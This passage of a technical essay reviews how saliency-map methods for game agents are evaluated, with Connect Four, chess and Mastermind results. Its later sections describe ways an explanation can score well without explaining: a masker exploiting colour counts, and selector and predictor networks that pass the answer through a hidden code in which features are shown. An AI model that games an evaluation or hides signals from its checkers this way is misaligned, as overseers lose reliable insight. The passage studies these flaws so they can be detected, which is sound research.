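$$\frac{\binom{3}{2}\binom{17}{1}+\binom{3}{3}}{\binom{20}{3}}=\frac{52}{1140}\approx 4.6\%$$

of cases. A method that only knew to pick the winner's own pieces would manage it in 18%. Partial Shapley values did so in at least 75% of positions, so they clearly contain information about the line. Yet DeepShap, Guided Backpropagation, gradient maps and LRP all did much better than Shapley values, and the FW method generally did worse.

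The FW method often failed because it selected pieces that gave a different reason for the same move. Suppose the winning move also blocks a line of the opponent's, and the agent gives it a probability of 0.95 on the full board. If the agent sees only its own three pieces, the probability is still 0.95. If it sees only the opponent's three pieces, it plays the same column as a block, with a probability of 0.93. The FW method minimises the squared difference from 0.95, which is 0 for the first selection and 0.0004 for the second, so it could easily select the opponent's pieces, none of which are in the ground truth. This could also explain why the method tended to find either all three ground-truth pieces or none when it had to pick a small set.

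The same map would not hurt the FW method's result in the tournament, because the player makes the winning move anyway. The method's results in the two tests are therefore compatible. It finds colours that are sufficient for the move, which is what the tournament rewards, but they may not be the colours that make the move a win.

Gradient maps and LRP did well on the winning-move test but only moderately in the tournament, which is harder to explain. Two differences between the tests could help explain this. The winning-move test uses only the top three pieces, while the tournament reveals the top half. Every position in the winning-move test also contains an immediate win, whereas most turns of a game do not. Gradient maps may find a completed threat easily but be less reliable in quieter positions. Wäldchen and colleagues don't break down the tournament results by stage of the game, so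 this is a guess.

Shapley values may have done worse because PI-50 has learned to cope with missing colours. If it sees two of its own pieces in a line and a third of unknown colour, it may play the winning column anyway. Revealing the third colour then changes little, and the three pieces share so little credit that an unrelated piece can receive more. This doesn't affect a gradient map, which measures only small changes around the full board. If this explanation is right, the test penalises Shapley values for correctly describing what the player needs.

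The winning-move test assumes that the network picks the winning move because of the pieces that form the line. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, distinguishes two kinds of comparison with a known answer. A comparison measures fidelity to the model if the way the data were generated allows only one explanation, but only plausibility if the answer comes from human judgement, because the model may have found another valid reason. The winning-move test falls between the two, since the rules determine which pieces form the line but not which pieces the network responds to.

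With a weak agent, such a test would mostly measure the agent. *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2023) makes this criticism of tests that compare maps of image classifiers with regions marked by people. Using only positions where PI-50 is at least 90% sure of a win reduces the problem but does not rule out cases like the double-purpose move above, where the agent may respond to the block as well as the win. Hiding the colours of the line and checking whether the agent still plays the move would identify those cases.

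### Guided Backpropagation and randomised networks

The most serious evidence against Guided Backpropagation comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). The paper introduced the sanity check that Huber and colleagues later ran on their Atari agents. The check replaces the network's learned parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, which should change the saliency map a lot.

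Adebayo and colleagues tested classifiers of photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. Randomising the networks' layers substantially changed the gradient and Grad-CAM maps, but Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly changed, even when every layer was random. In a second check, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks on them. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training images but could only guess on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, much as it did for a network trained on the correct labels.

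Its maps looked similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that marks outlines in a picture without using a neural network. Such a map does not help find what is wrong with a particular network. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) describe choosing between models that perform equally well by comparing how they behave, and such a map could not help with that either.

Guided Backpropagation looks good in the Connect Four results despite failing the randomisation checks. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, also contrasts this failure with the method's strong performance on other metrics. DeepShap has a better record. Its maps, listed as DeepLift SHAP in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), changed when the model's parameters were randomised.

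Guided Backpropagation can fail the randomisation check and still deserve its place in the tournament. The check measures whether a map depends on the network's parameters, while the tournament measures whether the highest-ranked colours help the player win. Some pieces, such as three in a row with an open cell at the end, matter to almost any competent player. A method that always marked them would win many games even if it produced the same map for every network.

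However, edge detection cannot explain the tournament result. An edge detector would respond to the outline of every piece, important or not, so a masker using it should do little better than chance. Guided Backpropagation won 86% of its games against random scores, so its maps must distinguish important pieces from unimportant ones. The method might do this mainly through PI-50's lower layers, whose small filters can detect neighbouring pieces of the same colour.

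Combining the two tests could settle this. The experiment would randomise PI-50's upper layers, compute Guided Backpropagation's maps from the damaged network, and use those maps to choose which colours the intact player sees. If the team won as often as before, the maps would not depend on what the upper layers had learned. If it did no better than with random scores, Guided Backpropagation would have passed the check on this agent. Wäldchen and colleagues report no such experiment.

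### Were the images too simple?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that Adebayo and colleagues' choice of images distorted their results. A correct map of a trained network highlights a handwritten digit, but a map of an untrained network may highlight it too because the picture contains nothing else. Similar maps therefore don't necessarily mean that the saliency method is at fault.

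They therefore designed tasks where a correct map of the trained network should differ from a map of an untrained one. In one, they cut off the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which digits were incomplete. On the same complete digit, Guided Backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for the trained and untrained networks. In another task, each picture combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. The trained network was right about 77% of the time. Gradient maps and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the relevant photograph, while their maps of an untrained network covered both.

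These results refute the strong claim that Guided Backpropagation's maps never depend on the network. They show less about the upper layers, because Yona and Greenfeld didn't randomise the trained networks layer by layer. Their evidence is also mostly example maps. Still, Guided Backpropagation's success in both Connect Four tests fits their account. Many pieces on a Connect Four board have nothing to do with a given move, so the board resembles the pictures with two photographs more than it resembles a single digit.

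If both methods pass once the tasks are better designed, the check is too weak to rank them. Even *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), which describes Guided Backpropagation as essentially an edge detector, presents the check only as a necessary condition for a good method. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) found that randomisation checks and faithfulness measures rank saliency methods differently, and they warn against choosing or rejecting a method by the randomisation check alone. This warning seems right, but if a method failed the check on the network someone wants to explain, that would still be a good reason to distrust the map.

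Adebayo and colleagues also found a problem that could affect the tournament's masker, which ranks pieces by absolute scores. Some methods multiply the gradient by the input. When the researchers randomised the top layers, these methods' signed scores soon lost any correlation with the originals, but their absolute scores still resembled them. The input partly explains the resemblance. In a picture of a digit, for example, the black background is zero, so multiplying by the input outlines the digit whatever the gradient is.

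On a Connect Four board, this effect cannot favour one piece over another because every piece enters the network as a 1 in its own colour's grid. The multiplication only removes the score in the other colour's grid. As Adebayo and colleagues note, the version of LRP used in the tournament is equivalent to gradient times input for networks of rectified units without bias terms (constants added to each unit's input). If this is roughly true of PI-50, gradient maps and LRP differ mainly in whether they include the score for the colour a piece doesn't have. This would explain why the two methods did about equally well in the tournament and why both did well in the winning-move test.

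### Checkmates with known reasons

Chess allows a similar comparison on a much larger scale. In *Check Mate*, Mücke and Pfahler (2022) used 30 million positions from games between people on Lichess. The king is not in check in about a third of them, in check but not checkmated in another third, and checkmated in the rest. They trained a network to tell the three classes apart, and it classified 99% of 10,000 new positions correctly.

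For each position, a program marked the squares that explain its class. For checkmate, these are the squares of all pieces whose removal would end the checkmate. For check, they are the start and end squares of all legal moves, since one legal move proves the position isn't checkmate. For positions without check, they are the squares the opponent controls, because the king is not on any of them. Mücke and Pfahler call these explanations "near ground-truth" because other explanations could be equally valid.

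They then compared the marked squares with the maps of several saliency methods. The table gives the correlation distance for five of them, where 0 means a perfect match and 1 means no linear relationship. Occlusion here sets one input at a time to zero. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual input:

| Method | No check | Check | Checkmate |
|---|---|---|---|
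| Occlusion | 1.02 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Gradient times input | 1.05 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.05 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Gradient map | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.53 |

Occlusion matches the checkmate explanations almost perfectly because both use the same definition. The program marks a piece if removing it ends the checkmate, and occlusion gives a piece a high score if removing it changes the network's output. The two should agree when the network is nearly always right. This result confirms that occlusion works as intended and that the network handles missing pieces well, but it doesn't show that occlusion is the best method for other questions. For positions without check, none of the methods matched the marked squares. The network probably recognises these positions in some other way, so this result is weak evidence about the methods.

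Mücke and Pfahler name Integrated Gradients as the closest method for checkmate, and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM, as the closest overall. They base this on two other distances, which depend on the size of the scores as well as their pattern. The marked squares have the value 1 and all others 0, so a method with large scores does badly even if it ranks the squares correctly. One of these distances is the largest error on any square. A blank map would score exactly 1 on it, while the best result for positions without check was 1.004. The correlation distance does not depend on the scale of the scores, so it avoids this problem and is closer to what a masker needs.

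By that measure, Guided Backpropagation did better than plain gradient maps for both check and checkmate, as it did in the Connect Four tournament. But gradient times input beat Guided Backpropagation for checkmate. In the tournament, LRP, a close relative of gradient times input, won only 38.5% of its games against Guided Backpropagation. So the chess results support part of the tournament ranking, though they come from a network that classifies positions, which may use the board differently from one that chooses moves.

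### Do the maps help chess players?

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, compared saliency maps with the judgement of chess experts and then tested whether the maps helped other players. They introduced SARFA, the method that later did well at explaining choices of action in Huber and colleagues' Atari tests. For chess, SARFA removes one piece at a time and recalculates how good each move is. It combines two numbers:

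$$S=\frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p},\qquad K=\frac{1}{1+D}$$

SARFA converts the values of all moves into probabilities, and Δp is how far the chosen move's probability falls when the piece is removed. D measures how much the removal changes the relative values of the other moves, and K falls as D rises. The score S is high only if Δp and K are both high. If Δp is 0.6 and K is 0.9, the piece scores 0.72. If K is 0.1 because the removal changes how the other moves compare, the score drops to 0.17. A queen that makes every move equally better gets a low score because removing it hardly changes the chosen move's probability.

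The researchers asked three experts to mark the important pieces in 100 chess puzzles, each with one correct move, and kept the pieces that at least two experts had marked. They used SARFA to explain the moves of Stockfish, a strong chess program. SARFA reached an area under the curve of 0.92, which means a random important piece scored higher than a random unimportant one 92% of the time. Two earlier methods, by Greydanus and colleagues and by Iyer and colleagues, did worse.

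Puri and colleagues also gave 15 puzzles to 40 club-level players. For each puzzle, a player saw either a plain board or a board with one of the three maps:

| | No map | SARFA | Greydanus and colleagues | Iyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 56.7% | 72.4% | 40.8% | 24.6% |
| Average time | 77.5 s | 67.0 s | 71.0 s | 102.3 s |

SARFA helped, but the other two maps made players less likely to find the answer than no map. (The paper's text describes the maps of Iyer and colleagues as marginally better than none, which contradicts these figures.) If the 600 attempts were evenly divided among the four conditions, each percentage has a standard error of about 4 points, so differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

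Like the Connect Four tournament, the study measures whether the highlighted pieces help a player find a good move, but with a person in place of PI-50. It does not show that players understood Stockfish better. A map of Stockfish's move gives hints about that move, which is usually the solution to the puzzle. A map that highlights the right pieces therefore makes the puzzle easier, while one that highlights irrelevant pieces misleads the player.

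SARFA both agreed with experts and helped players, but three methods are too few to establish a general link between the two, and none of them competed in the Connect Four tournament. As a warning about proxy tasks, Wäldchen and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Biessmann and Refiano whose title contains the claim that quality metrics with and without humans in the loop "are not correlated". A direct test of the tournament ranking would use different methods to choose which half of the colours to hide on Connect Four boards, then ask people to predict PI-50's move.

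Asking people whether they like an explanation would be a poor substitute. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested this with three groups of online workers who learned two chess tactics from a computer assistant. When a worker made a mistake in practice, the assistant recommended the best move. One group got no explanation, and another got placebo explanations such as "This move is the most advantageous", which added nothing to the recommendation. The third group got useful explanations, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". After up to ten practice puzzles, everyone solved five more without help and rated the assistant.

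Shymanski and colleagues conclude that most explanations increase satisfaction, whatever their quality, and that researchers should aim for explanations people can act on. They wrote the explanations themselves, so their study does not test any saliency method. But it shows why doing better than no explanation is too easy a test, and why a study of saliency maps should also include a placebo, such as the map with random scores in the Connect Four tournament. Puri and colleagues did not include one, but two of the methods they tested did poorly, so arbitrary highlighting is unlikely to have helped their players.

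### Several maps of the same agent

The choice of method also matters to researchers who use saliency maps to study how game-playing agents learn. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) add up the scores of the pixels in each object, such as the paddle in Pong, at points throughout training to track how much the agent relies on that object. They use the same screens each time, so changes in the totals must come from changes in the network.

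Beylier and colleagues caution that different saliency methods may give different maps of the same agent. They use LRP for their main analysis and repeat the key results with gradient maps, SmoothGrad and a method that blurs parts of the screen. They also test their interpretations against the agent's behaviour, for example by changing the colours of the bricks in Breakout and measuring how well the agent still plays. Researchers often skip this step. They cite a 2020 review by Atrey and colleagues, which found that only 7% of claims based on saliency maps had experimental support.

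Repeating an analysis with several saliency methods is sensible, but the Connect Four results suggest that the methods should not all count equally. If LRP and gradient maps compute nearly the same thing, their agreement is weak confirmation. SmoothGrad did far worse than either of them at identifying the colours PI-50 needed, so its disagreement with them may also mean little. Changing the game and watching how the agent responds provides evidence that does not depend on any saliency method.

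## What should the agent do when it sees too little to decide?

Wäldchen and colleagues compared full and partial Shapley values on the winning-move positions, where a good map should rank the three pieces of the winning line highest. For both PI-50 and PI-100, full Shapley values, which use boards with any number of hidden colours, did worse than partial Shapley values, which use boards with at most half the colours hidden. PI-100 had seemed well suited to full Shapley values because it had trained on boards with almost every share of the colours hidden.

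Unfamiliar inputs can explain this for PI-50 but not for PI-100. When there were 20 pieces on the board, more than half the colours were hidden on 45% of PI-100's training turns. Yet the researchers found that its output on such boards was essentially random in many positions.

"Random" here means arbitrary, not evenly spread. An arbitrary agent might give 90% to one column and then, after one more colour appears, 90% to another, although the new colour is no reason to prefer either. An agent that gave every column the same probability whenever it lacked information would do no harm, because the probability of the chosen move would stay constant while the first few colours appeared, and those steps would add nothing to any score.

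The agent's arbitrary preferences distort the scores more when they follow a pattern. Suppose the probability of the chosen move were off by about 0.3 on every board with fewer than half of 20 colours visible, independently for each board. Shapley values average over so many sets of colours that these errors would shift a piece's score by only about 0.02. But a network tends to make similar errors on similar boards. If it favours the chosen column by an extra 0.3 whenever a certain irrelevant piece is visible along with fewer than ten others, that piece gains 0.3 on half of all steps, or 0.15 in total. A piece in the winning line can easily score less than that if the agent still plays well when that piece is hidden.

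### Why the reward permits it

A small example shows how training can fail to determine the agent's output. The masker has hidden the colours of two pieces, and the number of pieces on the board implies that one is red and the other blue. This leaves two equally likely full boards, A and B. On board A, the third column leads to a quick win and the fifth to a quick loss. On board B, the third leads to the loss and the fifth to the win. Suppose the win is worth 0.6 after discounting, the loss is worth −0.6, and every other column is worth less than 0 on average.

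The third column, the fifth column and any mixture of the two all have an average return of 0, so the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer a 50:50 split to 90:10 or 100:0. Only the entropy term favours the even split, and going from 100:0 to 50:50 improves the objective by just 0.01 × ln 2, or about 0.007.

The same calculation works for any masked board. Write q_a for the average return of column a. If one ignores PPO's clipping and treats the opponent as fixed, the best policy under the training objective is

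$$p_a=\frac{\exp(q_a/0.01)}{\sum_b \exp(q_b/0.01)}$$

Two columns whose average returns differ by 0.001 get almost the same probability. A difference of 0.01 gives odds of 2.7 to 1 in favor of the column with the higher return, and 0.05 gives 148 to 1. So even a perfectly trained agent would spread its probability equally only where the columns' average returns are almost identical.

In real training, the network also has to learn these averages from individual games. A single win five steps later brings a return of 0.24, about twelve times the entropy term's maximum contribution. Good and bad luck cancel over many games on similar boards, but a position with 20 pieces can be masked in over a million ways, so most masked boards come up once or never. The network's output on them probably depends on the luck of recent games and on what it learned from other boards.

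Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that the weak entropy term may have caused the failure, but they report no run with a larger weight. At a weight of 0.1, a difference of 0.05 between two columns would give odds of only 1.6 to 1, as intended. But if one column is better than the other six by 0.24, the agent would play it only 65% of the time, even with every colour visible. A weight that rises with the share of hidden colours might avoid this.

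Some moves are better than others even when every colour is hidden. The central columns, for example, belong to more possible lines. An even spread across moves may therefore not be the right target either.

### What training leaves open

Wäldchen and colleagues conclude that training on partial inputs is not enough if the objective does not constrain the model's output on them. The lender who concealed a bias could make his second model do anything on unrealistic applications because no data constrained it there. The agent does train on masked boards, but where several moves earn the same reward, its behaviour is just as unconstrained.

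This also affects the defence against tampering. Wäldchen and colleagues expect that once the objective is well defined on partial inputs, anyone who wants to hide a bias would have to change the agent's behaviour in ways that performance tests can detect. In the example with boards A and B, however, someone could change the split between the third and fifth columns at will, and with it the map, and a performance test would not detect this because the average result would stay the same.

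### Predicting values instead of choosing moves

For games, they propose Q-learning as a remedy, which trains a network to predict the return of each move instead of adjusting the move probabilities directly. It relies on the Bellman equation, which sets a move's value equal to its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best move available afterwards.

In the example, the correct value of both columns is 0. A network that predicted 0.3 for the third column would be off by 0.3 on board A and by 0.9 on board B, and its mean squared error would rise from 0.36 to 0.45. The objective therefore penalises an arbitrary preference between the columns, even though acting on it would not lower the agent's expected result.

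A map of the agent's move still needs a rule that turns values into a choice. If the agent always plays the column with the highest value, tiny prediction errors determine which of several equal columns it picks, so the choice is arbitrary again. A softmax rule avoids this by giving each column a probability proportional to exp(q_a/T), where the temperature T sets how large a difference in value must be to matter. The best PPO policy above is itself a softmax with T = 0.01. With Q-learning, the researcher can choose a larger T for the map after training without making the agent play worse, but the scores will then depend on the chosen T.

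Q-learning may also produce a weaker player, which Wäldchen and colleagues consider an acceptable trade-off. Beechey and colleagues warn that agents trained with missing features may never converge to a stable policy, because the features they cannot see still affect what happens next.

PI-100 already has one output with a well-defined target, its value head. Anyone with the trained agent could repeat the winning-move test without further training, using ν_val instead of ν_pol. However, a map of the value can miss what matters for the move. Beechey and colleagues give an example from tic-tac-toe in which the agent must block a line to avoid losing to a perfect opponent. An agent that plays perfectly always draws, so the predicted result is 0 in every position. Every square therefore gets a score of zero, including the two opposing marks that make the block necessary.

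PI-100's value head should have less of this problem. It learned from games in which the agent moved with colours hidden, so hiding a threat can lower its estimate, since the agent might then fail to block. But the estimate averages over all boards that fit the visible colours, and many of those boards contain no threat.

### Allowing the answer "I don't know"

For supervised tasks such as classifying images, Wäldchen and colleagues suggest adding a default answer, "I don't know", that the objective prefers to a wrong answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one costs c, and the default earns 0. If the most likely class has probability p, naming it earns p − c(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if

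$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

With c = 3, the classifier should name a class only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. When too few pixels are visible, no class reaches this level, so the default is the best output.

The threshold also hides gradual evidence. If one feature raises the probability of the correct class from 0.2 to 0.6 and the next raises it to 0.8, the ideal output switches from the default to the class only at the second step, so the second feature gets all the credit when the features are added in that order. Averaging over many orders reduces this effect but does not remove it.

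Many classifiers may not need the default answer. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classification, is lowest when the output probabilities match the true probabilities of the classes given the visible input. If a cat and a dog are equally likely, an output of 90:10 has a higher expected loss than 50:50. The problem arises when training rewards only the chosen answer, as reinforcement learning does. The Connect Four agent has no default to choose because players cannot pass.

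Wäldchen and colleagues present Q-learning and the default answer as ideas in their conclusion and test neither of them.

### Averaging the original agent's moves

A different approach leaves the agent as it is. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, start from an agent that always sees everything and define what it would do if some features were missing. They call their framework SVERL. Its behaviour characteristic function is the average probability of a move over all states that match the current one in the visible features:

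$$\nu_{\text{beh}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi(a\mid X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]=\sum_{x'}p^{\pi}(x'\mid x_S)\,\pi(a\mid x')$$

Here π(a | x′) is the probability that the agent plays a in the full state x′, and p^π is how often each state occurs, given the visible features, when the agent follows its own policy. The formula applies conditional removal to an agent's moves. In the example, the full-information agent plays the third column on board A and the fifth on board B, so each column gets a probability of one half.

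The average of the agent's probabilities is the closest imitation of the original agent that the visible features allow. Several states can look the same when features are missing, and a policy that sees only the visible features must give an action the same probability g in all of them. The mean squared difference between g and the agent's real probabilities is smallest when g is their mean.

In their later paper, Beechey and colleagues explain why they prefer this to retraining. An agent that learns to maximise reward with missing features "solves a different optimisation problem", so its moves may differ from those the original agent would have made. If the original agent plays badly, the retrained one may not share its mistakes. They also reject replacing missing features with a placeholder when the agent never trained with one, since it hasn't learned that the placeholder means "unknown".

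The first objection applies to using PI-50 to explain the decisions of FI, the agent trained with full information. It does not apply to the tournament, where PI-50 is the agent under study. The second objection does not apply to PI-50, because PI-50 trained with hidden colours.

SVERL has a second function for the effect of features on the agent's results. The outcome characteristic function is

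$$\nu_{\text{out}}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\bigl[G\mid X_0=x\bigr]$$

where G is the discounted sum of rewards from state x onwards. The policy μ uses the average behaviour defined above whenever the agent is in state x, and the original policy π everywhere else. Any change in the result must then come from what the agent did not know in x. If the average includes moves that are illegal in x, the researchers remove them and rescale the remaining probabilities. Hiding only the colours in Connect Four does not create this problem.

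A self-driving car example shows how the two functions differ. At a junction, a sign shows that the destination is 10 miles to the right, and the car turns right, although the route to the left is just as short. The sign gets credit for the car's behaviour but not for the outcome, because the car would have arrived just as soon without it.

In the same example, ν_beh gives the distance credit even if the car ignores it. Beechey and colleagues describe one car that follows only the sign's direction and another that can also recognise the correct turn from the distance. If we assume that each car picks a turn at random when it lacks the information it uses, the direction gets all the credit for the first car's turn (0.5), while direction and distance get 0.25 each for the second. But the two cars behave identically when both features are visible, and each distance on this route always appears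 with the same direction, so ν_beh gives 0.25 to each feature for either car. Janzing and colleagues raised this objection to conditional removal.

### Learning the average by regression

Computing ν_beh exactly requires a sum over all states that match the visible features, which is impossible in large games. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train a second network to estimate it, as part of a method called FastSVERL:

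1. Take a state s from the original agent's play, and record the probability it gives to a move a.
2. Pick a random set C of features to keep, and replace all others with a value that never occurs in real states.
3. Train the second network to predict the recorded probability from the masked state.

The training minimises the squared error

$$L(\beta)=\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\pi(s,a)-\hat\pi(s,a\mid C;\beta)\bigr|^2$$

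where β stands for the second network's parameters. The loss normally cannot reach zero, because different full states can look the same after masking and the network must give them all the same answer. The best answer is their mean, which is ν_beh. Beechey and Şimşek prove that the network recovers it exactly if the network is flexible enough, training finds the global minimum, and every set C can occur.

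Both this network and PI-100 train on masked inputs, but only this one has a single best output for each input. In the example with two possible boards, an output of 90:10 instead of 50:50 adds 0.16 to the squared error for each of the two columns but doesn't change PI-100's expected reward. The network may still give poor estimates for rare masked states, but more training should improve them. In PI-100, only the weak entropy term favors an even split, however long it trains.

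Beechey and Şimşek tested their method on grid worlds and on Mastermind, a game where the player guesses a hidden code and gets clues about how close each guess was. The smallest version has 53 states and eight features, so they could compute the exact answers. They trained networks for the behaviour function, the outcome function and the resulting Shapley values. All three reached a mean squared error below 0.01, averaged over all states and features, in 20 runs. A squared error of 0.01 means a typical error of 0.1, which could still change the order of features with similar scores. Networks that relied on another network's estimates were less accurate than those that used exact values.

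The method seems to scale well. In grid worlds with more and more dimensions, the amount of training needed to reach a fixed loss grew with the number of states but hardly with the number of features. These are the results for the behaviour function in three large versions of Mastermind, averaged over ten runs:

| Features | States (at least) | Training updates | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 43 million | 1.10 million | 0.0038 |
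| 30 | 3.5 billion | 1.29 million | 0.0036 |
| 36 | 280 billion | 1.18 million | 0.0037 |

We can learn little about accuracy from the final losses. Even a perfect network would have a loss above zero, so we can't tell how much of the 0.0037 is error. The table shows that training settles after a manageable number of updates, but not whether the result is correct.

In one variant, the researchers dropped the network for the behaviour function. For each value of ν_beh, they picked one random state that matched the visible features and used the agent's probability there. This is a very noisy estimate of the average over matching states, but squared-error training averages out the noise. In the smallest version of Mastermind, this variant halved the total training time and gave Shapley values as accurate as those from exact behaviour values. It could be harder to use in Connect Four, where a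 board with most of its colours visible may match no stored position except itself.

Beechey and Şimşek also fitted the agent's value estimates by regression on masked states, again with low error where they could check it. This is some evidence that values can still be learned when many features are missing. It does not test the Q-learning remedy, because the agent never had to play with missing features.

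Regression could also help test the explanation for PI-100's failure. One could train a network of the same size to imitate FI on boards masked exactly as in PI-100's training, then repeat the winning-move test with full Shapley values. If the Shapley values picked out the line more reliably for this network than for PI-100, the objective would be the likely cause of the failure, although FI's greater strength could also explain some of the improvement.

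### Two players, one masked board

The two kinds of training can lead to different moves even when both work perfectly. If the fourth column instead led to a slower win on both boards A and B, worth 0.3, the full-information agent would never play it, because it can always identify which column wins faster.

| | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-information agent, board A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
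| Full-information agent, board B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Imitator, two colours hidden | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reward-trained agent, two colours hidden | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |

The imitator, which computes ν_beh, picks one of the two quick wins at random and loses half the time. The agent trained for reward plays a safe move that the full-information agent would not make on either board.

Their Shapley values differ too. Suppose the real board is A and the two hidden colours are the only features. Revealing either colour determines the other, so both players then choose the third column. For the imitator, the first colour revealed raises the probability of that column from 0.5 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each colour scores 0.25. For the reward-trained agent, the probability rises from 0 to 1, so each colour scores 0.5. Under the outcome function, revealing either colour raises the expected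 return from 0 to 0.6, so each scores 0.3.

The imitator's scores show which colours one needs to know to predict the full-information agent's move, while the reward-trained agent's scores show which colours change what a player does when it has to make the best of incomplete information. The imitator's scores are the relevant ones for explaining an existing agent that always sees the full board. SVERL also lets researchers explain the full-information agent directly, without the loss of playing strength that masked training caused.

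The tournament needs an agent trained for reward, because it relies on better information leading to better play. An agent that imitates another can play worse when given more information. Beechey and colleagues found such a case in a simulated taxi that has to pick up a passenger and take them to a destination. In one state where the passenger was still waiting, showing the taxi the destination but not the passenger's location made it more likely to drive to the destination empty, because the original agent goes there once it has a passenger. The destination therefore got a negative score for performance.

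With such a player in the tournament, a masker could lose games by revealing a colour that really influenced the original agent. A fairer way to test saliency maps with an imitator would be to count how often the imitator repeats the original agent's move.

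## Can a method score well without explaining the decision?

A masker can win games by giving the player useful information without showing what mattered for the agent's move. The rules of Connect Four make this easy. Wäldchen and colleagues note that the two colours must balance, but they don't consider how a masker could use this. The loophole follows from the rules and from how they trained PI-50, though they report no test of it.

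### Showing only the red pieces

On a board with 20 pieces, ten red and ten blue, the masker may reveal the colours of ten. If it reveals all the red ones, the remaining pieces must be blue, so the player can work out the whole board. This works on every turn. Red moves first, so a board with 21 pieces has 11 red ones, and the masker may then reveal the colours of 11 pieces.

A player that could count would then play as if it saw the whole board, and should win about half its games against the team with the full board, compared with the tournament's best result of 29.4% against that team. But the map behind this strategy doesn't explain the agent's moves, because it gives every red piece a high score and every blue piece a low one regardless of the move.

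PI-50 may not be able to exploit this. There are 184,756 ways to reveal the colours of ten of 20 pieces, and only two of them show a single colour, so a random half-mask does this about once in 92,000 times. PI-50 never saw such a case in training, because its masks hid the colours of at most nine of 20 pieces. The closest case was a board with nine hidden pieces of the same colour, which turns up on about one in 84,000 turns with 20 pieces.

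But PI-50 often met easier versions of the same puzzle. Whenever all the hidden pieces have the same colour, the player can identify them by counting the visible ones:

| Colours hidden, out of 20 | Chance that all of them are the same colour |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 47% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 5 | 3.3% |
| 7 | 0.31% |
| 9 | 0.012% |

Counting would therefore have helped PI-50 somewhat in training. It is also easy for a network, since a single unit can add up the red grid and subtract the blue one. It is unknown whether PI-50 learned to do this, and whether counting would still work with ten hidden colours. A player trained together with a masker that always shows red would face such boards on every turn. It would not have to count, because it could learn to treat every piece of unknown colour as blue.

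A weaker form of the loophole could affect real saliency methods. If the masker hides five red and five blue pieces, 252 arrangements fit what the player sees. If it hides eight of one colour and two of the other, only 45 do, and with nine and one, only ten. A method may rightly reveal more pieces of one colour, for example when the opponent's pieces form the threat that the agent has to block. But the player then benefits both from seeing the threat and from having less to guess about the hidden pieces.

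### Possible masks and typical masks

The claim that PI-50 stays on-manifold is nearly true if "on-manifold" means that the inputs could have occurred in training, but it doesn't cover how often they occurred. Saliency methods select pieces using the full board, so their masks may concentrate on patterns that random selection hardly ever produces. On those boards, the player has to generalise from quite different masks seen in training.

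A method's win rate may therefore depend partly on how familiar its masks look to the player. The higher rates of illegal moves under Guided Backpropagation and the FW method could be a sign of this, though there are other explanations. Several measurements would help:

- Enter "always show red" in the tournament. If it clearly beats Random, PI-50 can use the count.
- Record how many red and blue pieces each method reveals, and compare this with random masks.
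- Train a classifier to tell each method's masks from random ones, and check whether PI-50 plays worse on masks that are easy to tell apart, after allowing for how much they reveal.
- Repeat the tournament with a rule that the masker must reveal equal numbers of both colours, as nearly as possible. With 20 pieces, every method would then leave 252 arrangements open.

The last of these would close the loophole without retraining the agent. It would also stop a method from showing all the important pieces when most are the same colour, but if the method can reveal the colours of ten pieces, five of each colour are enough to show most threats.

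### Passing the answer through the mask

If a player and a masker train together, they can develop a code. Suppose every column contains at least one piece, and the masker reveals the colour of the top piece only in the column it recommends. A player that has learned this convention can choose the right column without looking at any colour. This is called encoding, because the information lies in which features are visible rather than in their values.

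In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) found such codes in methods that train one network to select features and another to predict the answer from them. One of these methods, L2X, classified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy when the predictor received only one pixel of each picture, compared with 97.8% for a network that received whole pictures. One pixel's brightness can't distinguish ten digits, so the selector must have recognised the digit and encoded the answer in the pixel's location.

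The training objective encourages the selector to encode the class in its choice of features. Jethani and colleagues prove that the best selector reveals at most one feature per input if the input determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and the objective penalises larger selections. A 784-pixel picture has far more locations than the selector needs to encode ten digits.

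To detect such codes, they trained a separate network, EVAL-X, on randomly masked pictures. Each pixel is visible with a probability of one half, regardless of what the picture shows. The pattern of gaps therefore contains no information about the digit during training, and EVAL-X has no reason to learn a code. They then gave it the pixels that each method had selected:

| Method | Accuracy of the method's own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X |
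|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
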